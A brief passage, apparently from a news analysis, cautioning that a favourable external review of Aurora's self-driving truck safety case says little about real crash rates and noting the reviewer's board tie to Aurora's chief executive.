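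This is a favourable judgement of Aurora's argument, but it is weaker evidence about how often the trucks will crash. A well-structured safety case can still rest on a mistaken assumption, as the proofs for the racing car relied on its scanner detecting every wall. Reviewers who check only a sample of the evidence can also miss a serious gap. Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, although Aurora said he had no part in selecting the project or influencing its findings.
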